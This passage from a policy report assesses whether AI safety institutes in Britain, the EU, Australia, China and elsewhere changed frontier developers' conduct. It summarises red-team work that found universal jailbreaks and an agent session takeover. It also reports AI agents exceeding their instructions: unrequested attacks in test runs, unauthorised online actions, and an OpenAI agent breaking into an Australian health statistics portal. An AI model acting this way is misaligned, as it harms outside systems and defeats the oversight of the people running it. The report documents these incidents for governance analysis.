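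The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a system's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained the filters that detect dangerous content. The institute then tested again and, according to OpenAI, concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

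In July 2025 the American centre's testers discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of manipulating the agent, they could take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic's experience was similar. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both governments' testers examined several versions of the filters it uses to block jailbreaks, before and after it released the models. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, design documents and live data from the filters. They found several ways past the filters, and Anthropic used the findings to improve them. In one case, it restructured the safeguards to deal with a whole class of weaknesses instead of a single attack.

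This counts as changed conduct on the five-level scale, and the links between the finding and the fix are unusually clear. The restructuring is especially persuasive evidence because a company that only wanted good publicity could have made a smaller repair and thanked the testers just as warmly.

The evidence still comes almost entirely from the two companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration in general terms and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST also cites those posts when it credits the American centre with concrete security improvements. The four organisations agree, but nobody outside the collaboration has checked the fixes. The companies had an interest in showing that their products were becoming safer, and the institutes in showing that their work was useful.

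The companies might also have found the problems without help. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses. But the American testers broke into a version of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had already released, so the company's own checks had missed those flaws. Anthropic argues that public programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtle attacks that require deep knowledge of the system. That seems plausible, and it suggests that without the institutes the companies would have fixed some of these weaknesses later and perhaps left a few in place.

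It is harder to say how much the fixes reduced risk. OpenAI acknowledges that the British testers had information real attackers wouldn't have, and that it had turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. This helped the testers find more weaknesses, but some of those would have been very hard for a criminal to discover. There were also still other ways to get past the safeguards. The institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, from December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still bypass those of every system they had examined, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*.

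Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the benefit further because users can remove their safeguards. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A stronger filter at OpenAI can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers, but perhaps only until an open model acquires it. That delay is still valuable if hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems.

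### What followed the tests of 2026

By 2026 the institute was testing models that could do much more on their own. The results were more alarming, but it is less clear that anyone acted differently because of them.

Mint reports that the institute had early access to Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic initially restricted because of its cyber capabilities. Safety bodies would hope to influence decisions like this, but Anthropic tests its own models for these capabilities and could have reached the same decision alone. Early access shows that the institute could have contributed. Crediting it would require further evidence, such as a record that Anthropic changed its plans after receiving the institute's results.

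OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. The institute tested it before release in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

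The published result therefore came too late to affect the initial release. OpenAI may have received the findings privately beforehand, and it did limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But it had been warning since early August that the model might reach the company's own highest level of cyber risk, and the limits followed from a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself. They mainly restrict what users can do with Astra, and filters on users' requests may not stop a model from attacking targets nobody has mentioned.

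In August the institute reported on 122 test runs of AI agents. In ten of them, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions online. The numbers are too small to estimate reliably how often this would happen elsewhere, but they show that agents can repeatedly exceed their instructions without causing a disaster that makes the news.

The government did act on this kind of risk two months later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, where something goes wrong but causes little or no harm. An agent's unsanctioned action during a test is a good example of a near miss, so the August findings would have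 been relevant.

Public incidents are a more obvious explanation. On 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask what the government had learned from the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). When Narayan presented the October measures, he pointed to an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website. The institute's tests alone are unlikely to have brought the subject to the minister's attention, but they may have helped officials understand what had happened and decide what to prepare for, which would be conceptual use.

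The same announcement describes work that comes closer to reducing risk. In two pilots, the government used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own computer systems. The Tribune adds that the government's monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, which gives attackers less time to exploit each one, whoever built their tools. The government didn't need any developer's permission to make these repairs. It is unclear how much the institute's model tests contributed to them, since governments have long had other reasons to protect their computers.

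### The frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms. That autumn, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

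No bill followed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This works well enough for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it doesn't cover an agent that breaks out during a developer's tests, before any hospital or bank uses it. In a December debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP regretted that there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session and called for a stronger legal remit for the institute.

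Ministers have sometimes used the institute as an answer to such demands. When Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, he named the institute first, according to Westminster Brief. Brunsson's theory would predict this, since a respected institute can satisfy critics who might otherwise insist on a law. But the government also had an economic reason not to legislate. Clark had spoken of fast and wide adoption of AI, and ministers with that aim might have avoided a bill even without the institute.

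The incidents of summer 2026 made the government's position harder to defend. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* quotes Narayan as saying in August that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if that seemed the right approach. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

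In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 to raise security standards for essential services and their suppliers. The changes could cover loss of control, which would be a notable step, but the bill mainly concerns organisations that attackers might target. Better defences at a water company would help whatever the source of an attack, but they would not give the institute a right to see a model or delay its release. The government has also used the word "explore" in the past to avoid committing itself to the climate committee's recommendations.

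Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, and concluded that laws need expert institutions to support them. Britain now has the opposite problem with frontier AI, as it has more than a hundred experts but no law for them to help enforce. Narayan could only appeal to the developer of a dangerous model: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

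Parliament has since made a more detailed proposal. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's answer:

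- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
- The institute would supply the technical evidence.
- A separate regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training or tests, block a release and suspend a service.

By convention, the government replies to such reports within two months, so its reply should come around mid-January 2027. The proposal will remain a recommendation until then, and probably well after, because a bill would take time to pass and a new regulator would have to hire staff.

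The committee's work also counts against Brunsson's explanation. If the institute had quietened critics, we would expect legislators to have pressed less hard for a law as its reputation grew. Instead, they praised its expertise and argued that this was not enough. They could also point to the institute when anyone doubted that the British state could understand frontier models well enough to regulate them.

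### Candour, speed and dependence

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies tell a partner more than they would tell a regulator. The 2025 tests fit this argument well. The companies gave the testers unfinished safeguards and internal documents that a legislator might not have thought to demand, and their engineers talked to the testers weekly or even daily. Fixes took days or months, while a formal order could have started a legal dispute.

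The evidence for candour comes from companies that agreed to cooperate, and nobody has published an equally detailed account of the developers that withheld their models in 2024. Legal powers and cooperation can coexist, as they do in America's accident investigations. The Commons committee's plan is meant to combine them by keeping the tester separate from the regulator. Some tension would remain, because a company would know that anything it told the institute frankly might become evidence for the regulator.

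Critics of the voluntary system worry about what happens when a company's interests diverge from the institute's. In 2024, PoliticsHome quoted one who warned the government not to wait "for companies to stop cooperating" before preparing to regulate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI on a four-point scale. The British institute is rated "adequate" for accountability, because it publishes reports and software and answers questions in Parliament, but "failing", the lowest grade, for the power to correct or stop an AI system, because its work depends entirely on companies' cooperation. Rost also points out that nobody has to tell Parliament if a company refuses access. He stresses that these are one analyst's judgements, but the facts behind the lowest rating are hardly in dispute.

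Dependence could also affect the institute's judgement, because testers who need access to a company's next model may hesitate to embarrass the company over its current one. The wider British programme increasingly relies on the same companies. Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports their support for the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems reliable and under control. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the government's biosecurity work. Although the credits are for a separate programme, accepting them gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

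The institute's defenders can reply that the companies need its expertise too, and that its approval would be less useful to them if they seemed to control it. It has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its partners, such as the weaknesses in every system it tested and Astra's unrequested attacks. Mint reports that many of its staff privately want more government intervention in AI, which suggests that they haven't adopted the industry's outlook.

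But the same staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders would struggle to discover if the institute had softened a finding. Parliament has had difficulty even arranging a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and then been given a date when MPs would be away. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, on the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four developers. The delay may have been just poor administration in a busy summer, but the MPs had needed the meeting to finish an inquiry.

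On balance, voluntary access has worked well for repairing safeguards, where the company and the institute want largely the same thing. A developer loses little by fixing a weakness that would have embarrassed it later. Delaying a profitable model is much more expensive, and there is no publicly known case in which the institute asked for a delay and got one. Supporters of the voluntary system could argue that the institute makes such requests in private, while critics could argue that it avoids making them because it expects companies to refuse. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Requiring the institute to tell Parliament when a company refused access or ignored a serious finding would help settle the question, even if the institute had to keep the technical details secret.

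A law would still leave the institute partly dependent on American companies and their government. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and most of the other leading developers whose models the institute tests are also American. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong commercial reason to comply. But it could not easily force them to hand over a model that the White House had asked them to keep in the United States, and they might respond to the requirement by releasing models later in Britain than elsewhere.

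## The European Union and smaller institutes: whether legal powers make the difference

The European Union already has much of the law that the British committee wants. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information about the most capable models, and the Commission can fine the companies that make them. Australia gave its new safety institute no such powers. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems, and the EU and Australia both tried to find out what had happened.

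### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Act places further duties on companies with the most capable models, which it treats as a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. The company must notify the Commission that it is developing such a model, assess and reduce the risks, have outside experts test the model, monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

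For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. That changed on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists what the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now do:

- request documents and information
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require the company to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

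A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office's powers have limits. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules. The office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not the powers over general-purpose models.

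### Questions, but no fines yet

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In some, the office asked leading developers how they secured their models, used outside testers and monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Those requests were about transparency and copyright, so the number of companies contacted is weak evidence of enforcement on catastrophic risk.

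The requests seem to have been binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for certain other AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, but Mondaq explains that a separate article lets the Commission require answers from the makers of general-purpose models. In any case, the leading developers answered.

The agents' break-ins then gave the office a harder problem. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met the office's scientific advisory panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the questions to Anthropic and OpenAI as an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious a month later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that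 an investigation was also possible.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This limits what the Commission can learn from mandatory reports, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

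The Act may not cover these incidents. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, whereas the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept the official's reading, the Commission could act after a test goes wrong but might have little authority over how a company runs its tests.

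By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluations, restrictions or fines under its new powers. On the five levels of action, Europe has a rule, and the body responsible for it has begun to use it. There is no public evidence yet that the questions led a developer to change a model. But four months is a short time for a regulator, and the office was still analysing the first answers in November.

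Virkkunen has made almost the same appeal as Narayan, the British minister. She said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The difference is that the Commission may be able to stop a company that does so anyway.

### Whether developers acted before enforcement

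The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the best place to look for changes that companies made in advance. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should set out in advance which risks they will look for and what they will do about them.

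OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed it and are implementing it, and that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025 to improve how they manage risks. The office still prefers to start with these talks.

Companies that signed the Commission's code made a fairly specific commitment, but it is less certain that signing changed much. The Commission has an interest in presenting its code as a success, and in its general statement it doesn't identify a safeguard that a company added because of the code. Several signatories had also published their own safety policies before the code existed, so they were in part promising to continue what they were already doing.

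The companies that received the copyright requests are better evidence of what happens without enforcement. A year after the duty to publish training summaries began, more than 30 of them had neither published one nor joined the talks. Some may have offered only older models, for which summaries are not due until 2027. Even so, a duty that nobody could enforce seems to have affected them much less than the large developers, which were in regular contact with the office and had more to lose.

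The Commission's coming enforcement powers did not guarantee it access either. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting hands-on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's advisory institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, though, voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic may have been wary of a future regulator, as the Centre for Future Generations had predicted companies would be. But Britain also had more experienced testers and a longer relationship with the company, so its lack of powers may not explain why it got access and the Commission did not. Since August the Commission has been able to demand such access, and its response to the next restricted model will show whether it is willing to.

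### An Australian institute with no power to regulate

Australia has no frontier developer of its own. On 25 November 2025, ministers Ayres and Charlton announced an AI Safety Institute that would test models, share information and advise where laws needed updating (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Australia's ABC News (2026) puts the institute's funding at A$29.9 million over four years. The advertisement for its head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, stated that the institute was neither a regulator nor a statutory body.

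A week after the announcement, the government shelved ten mandatory AI rules that a former industry minister had proposed (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). This fits Brunsson's theory, in which a new institute would make it easier to drop binding rules. Ministers gave another reason. In a mid-2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton argued that regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer goods already understood their fields and could apply existing laws sooner than a new AI regulator could. Both explanations may be partly right.

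The institute started slowly. On 25 May 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which covers a new agreement with Britain, still described it as "currently being established". Charlton said soon afterwards that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operation. Planning papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law include performance indicators and a framework for evaluating the institute. Most safety bodies don't seem to have had these at the start.

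### Who knew about the health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and ministers called the direct impact minor.

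Emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament show how news of the breach spread. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time, so the breach is dated a day later than in some reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach |
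| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials had learned of it |
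| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public |

The institute therefore learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's email, and had no known part in discovering it. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but officials added to it because nobody had arranged for AI incidents to be reported directly to the government's AI specialists. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI agreed that the breach might never have become known without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

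OpenAI then changed its practices. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in training in real time during tests and receives an alarm if they use the internet in unintended ways. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. It also promised to notify victims even before it fully understands an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

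The evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct comes mostly from the company itself, although the state could confirm the New South Wales warning. The attack on Hugging Face had already prompted OpenAI's internal review, and the prime minister and a parliamentary committee had then publicly criticised the company. There is no sign that the institute asked for the changes.

The government's own response has mostly been a commitment. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it plans a regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks. The law is due to go to parliament in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains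 that, until then, the review creates no duty to report and sets no date for one.

The breach does not fully explain this plan, because Albanese had already promised legal standards for AI in July, before his government knew about the portal. AAP's *Getting this right* describes his July speech as a move away from the earlier light-touch approach. The breach probably made the plan stricter and easier to defend. The institute may have advised on the plan, since advising on legislation is one of its tasks, but the government has not published the full review, and there is no public evidence linking the plan to the institute's work.

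### Six other countries

Most other national institutes also work in countries that import their frontier models, or that have far fewer leading developers than the United States. The funding figures come from the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison and may be out of date.

| Country | Form | Early funding | Power over developers | Documented effect on another institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
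| Canada | Government institute working with research bodies | C$50 million over five years | None | Agreed to share testing methods with Australia's institute |
| Japan | Unit in a government technology agency | Unclear | None | Helped lead joint tests with other institutes |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute | Not established | None; a ministry enforces the country's AI law | Not established |
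| Singapore | Existing research centre with an added role | S$50 million for the whole centre in 2022 | None | Led joint tests with other institutes |
| India | Network of universities and research bodies | Not established | None | Not established |
| France | Network of existing public bodies | Unclear | None | Not established |

Where an effect is "not established", the body may still have had one. The effects that do appear are modest. In the joint tests, institutes ran the same exercises on the same models and compared their methods. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* says that Australia took part in tests of how models work in different languages and of the risks from AI agents. Such exercises can improve how institutes test, but they aren't evidence that a ministry changed a policy or that a company changed a model.

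A small institute has to decide what it can usefully test. The Australian blog hey.paris argues that evaluating a model after its worldwide release is "less prevention than documentation". It suggests that Australia specialise, for example in how models perform with Indigenous names or local regulations. Such tests would help Australian agencies but do little to reduce the risk from biological weapons. For catastrophic risks, a small institute may contribute more by checking a larger institute's results or helping its own government prepare for an attack.

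### What so few cases can show

The European Union is the only one of these eight cases in which the safety body itself can enforce rules on frontier developers. It also has a market of about 450 million people, so developers would have good reason to listen to it even if its law were weaker. If Australia passed an identical law, a company would lose much less by withdrawing a model there. With one regulator and only four months of enforcement, nobody can separate the effect of the EU's powers from the effect of its size.

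The cases are also connected, because all these governments deal with the same few companies. If OpenAI monitors its agents more closely after complaints from the Australian government, Europeans benefit too. If it improves its safeguards to satisfy the EU, risks will appear to fall in Australia even if the Australian institute has no influence. A comparison between countries would miss both effects. Researchers would learn more by following one company over time and establishing which government asked for a change and when.

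A few cases are enough to show that legal powers are not always necessary to change companies' conduct. Before the EU could fine anyone, OpenAI and Anthropic repaired weaknesses that British testers had found. Legal powers are also not enough to keep a regulator informed, since the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers despite having a reporting law. These cases don't show how much difference powers make on average. An expensive demand, such as delaying a release, would be a clearer test, but the Commission has not yet publicly made such a demand.

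### Whether advisers adapt faster than regulators

Supporters of advisory bodies argue that AI changes too quickly for legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. In that time Britain founded its institute and began testing models. An advisory body can switch from testing chatbots to testing agents as soon as its staff see a new danger, while a regulator may first have to work out whether the law covers it, as the Commission now must with models that are still being tested. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that governments should ideally begin by gathering information and move quickly to firmer measures once they know enough.

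That plan is weakest at the move to firmer measures. Britain has been gathering information since 2023 and still has no frontier AI law. Australia's move from an advisory institute to a bill will have taken more than a year, and it depended on a change of policy and an embarrassing break-in.

Regulators can do some things quickly. The AI Office sent its first questions about three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and the EU can update the code of practice without amending the Act. Advisory bodies aren't always quick. Australia's was still setting up six months after it was announced, whereas Singapore built on an existing centre and had already probed a frontier model for weaknesses by 2024. Staff, money and earlier experience seem to affect a body's speed at least as much as its legal form.

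An adviser's speed is also less useful when a company refuses to act, because the adviser cannot force a change and even a slow regulator eventually can. Under Australia's plan for 2027, the institute could change its tests as models change, and a regulator would act on the results. The government has not yet said how much money or how many staff either body would get for this work.

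## China: a network of institutes without its own staff or powers

Chinese regulators can already delay the release of AI products. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that companies released several major products once the rules had taken effect. The country's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has no such authority, but it could still reduce risks if it influenced the officials who do.

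### Eight founders, one address

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, sorts the association's eight founders into three kinds:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
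- think tanks with government ties: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development).

Both think tanks work under the industry ministry. CAICT tests AI systems and has studied AI security since at least 2018. CCID, which coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, is a more surprising choice because Singer and colleagues found little connection to AI in its work. They suggest that CCID might provide administrative support or speak for people who want faster AI development.

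Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. The association's address and phone number are there, as are many of its experts. Academics in China often advise senior officials, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so a Chinese university is closer to government than most Western ones. Tsinghua also has long experience of working with foreigners. Andrew Yao, Tsinghua's most celebrated computer scientist, also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so he has a role at two of the eight founding institutions.

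A few days before the launch in February 2025, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) examined the association's website. The site listed ten experts but no director, and many of its links didn't work. The list of founders omitted two obvious candidates, a safety institute for the city of Beijing and a similarly named group in Shanghai.

### The people behind it

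Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association. One of them, Yao, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has publicly praised his work. Yao is one of the most outspoken Chinese scientists on catastrophic risk. He told the audience at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

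Xue Lan, the policy specialist, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Of the four, he seems to have the most direct way to influence domestic policy.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a Tsinghua centre on international security. She announced the association's creation in Paris and in a newspaper article for foreign readers, though the association's website didn't mention her in 2025. In the article she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, about models that anyone can download. She accepted that criminals might misuse such models more easily, but argued that openness makes problems easier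 to find.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and he directs the Beijing city institute that isn't among the founders. In September 2024, while groups were still competing to become China's safety institute, he showed the United Nations a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is what CnAISDA's Chinese name means.

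All four were well connected before the association existed, so whatever they achieve now might have happened without it. Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly because its successful launch would give its members more political standing. That is plausible but very hard to observe from outside.

### Why it mainly represents China abroad

Singer and colleagues wrote the first detailed study of the association for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, in June 2025. They used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents to describe the association's structure and leading figures, trace where the idea came from, and consider what it meant for Chinese policy.

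They concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI. Its organisers had launched it at a summit in Paris, introduced it to foreigners as China's version of an AI safety institute and given it an English-only website. Unlike the British and American institutes, it showed few signs of taking on domestic work. Even its name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

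The document that the association presented in Paris called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence. But all six of its proposals concerned international cooperation, and none gave a task to a Chinese ministry.

Events before the launch support the Carnegie finding. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the ten initial members, and DigiChina judged that this was at least partly because China had no such institute. In July 2024, the Communist Party had called for a domestic system to supervise AI safety, which led many observers to expect an institute that would test models. AI Frontiers describes what China created as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

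The study could not establish which part of the government backed the association. Fu had said only that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had set up the association with government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fits the guess about the NDRC but doesn't show who, if anyone, gives the association instructions.

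Official support had still brought no staff or budget by that October, so any work of persuading ministries fell to the association's members.

The network's international role is also limited. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI, one of the network's founders, on a trade blacklist. The listing discourages Americans from technical exchanges with BAAI, though it doesn't forbid all contact. Other countries have been more willing to work with BAAI, and Singapore has joined it in looking for weaknesses in AI systems.

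The Carnegie study came out four months after the launch, too early for most new organisations to have much domestic work to show, but its main finding has held up. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a workshop that CnAISDA organised on 18 July 2026 during Shanghai's World AI Conference. Three Tsinghua centres were among the co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

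At the workshop, Yao named misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI. Xue and two other speakers presented work on measuring countries' AI capabilities, on safety tests and on a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety practices are. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should play, which CnAISDA had apparently not settled seventeen months after its launch. The hosts did not mention any agreement or decision in their account.

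### Who wrote China's recent measures

While the association was meeting foreigners, other Chinese institutions produced a series of pledges, standards and rules on frontier AI.

| Measure | Who produced it | Known link to CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | An industry alliance that works with CAICT | CAICT is a founder; the association released a new version in July 2025 |
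| Frontier risk framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | The laboratory is a founder |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and the industry ministry | Indirect: two founders work under the industry ministry |
| Safety benchmark, begun July 2026 | A research centre under the industry ministry | The centre is not a founder |
| Mandatory standard for agents, in draft | Drafters not reported | None known |
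| Governance framework 3.0, September 2026 | A national standards committee, guided by the CAC | None known, though founders may have contributed |
| Draft export rules, October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries | None known |

The links in the last column are weaker evidence than they may seem. China has a limited number of leading AI institutions, and most have ties to a ministry, so many AI policies would probably have some link to a CnAISDA founder even if the association did nothing.

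### Company pledges and a laboratory's red lines

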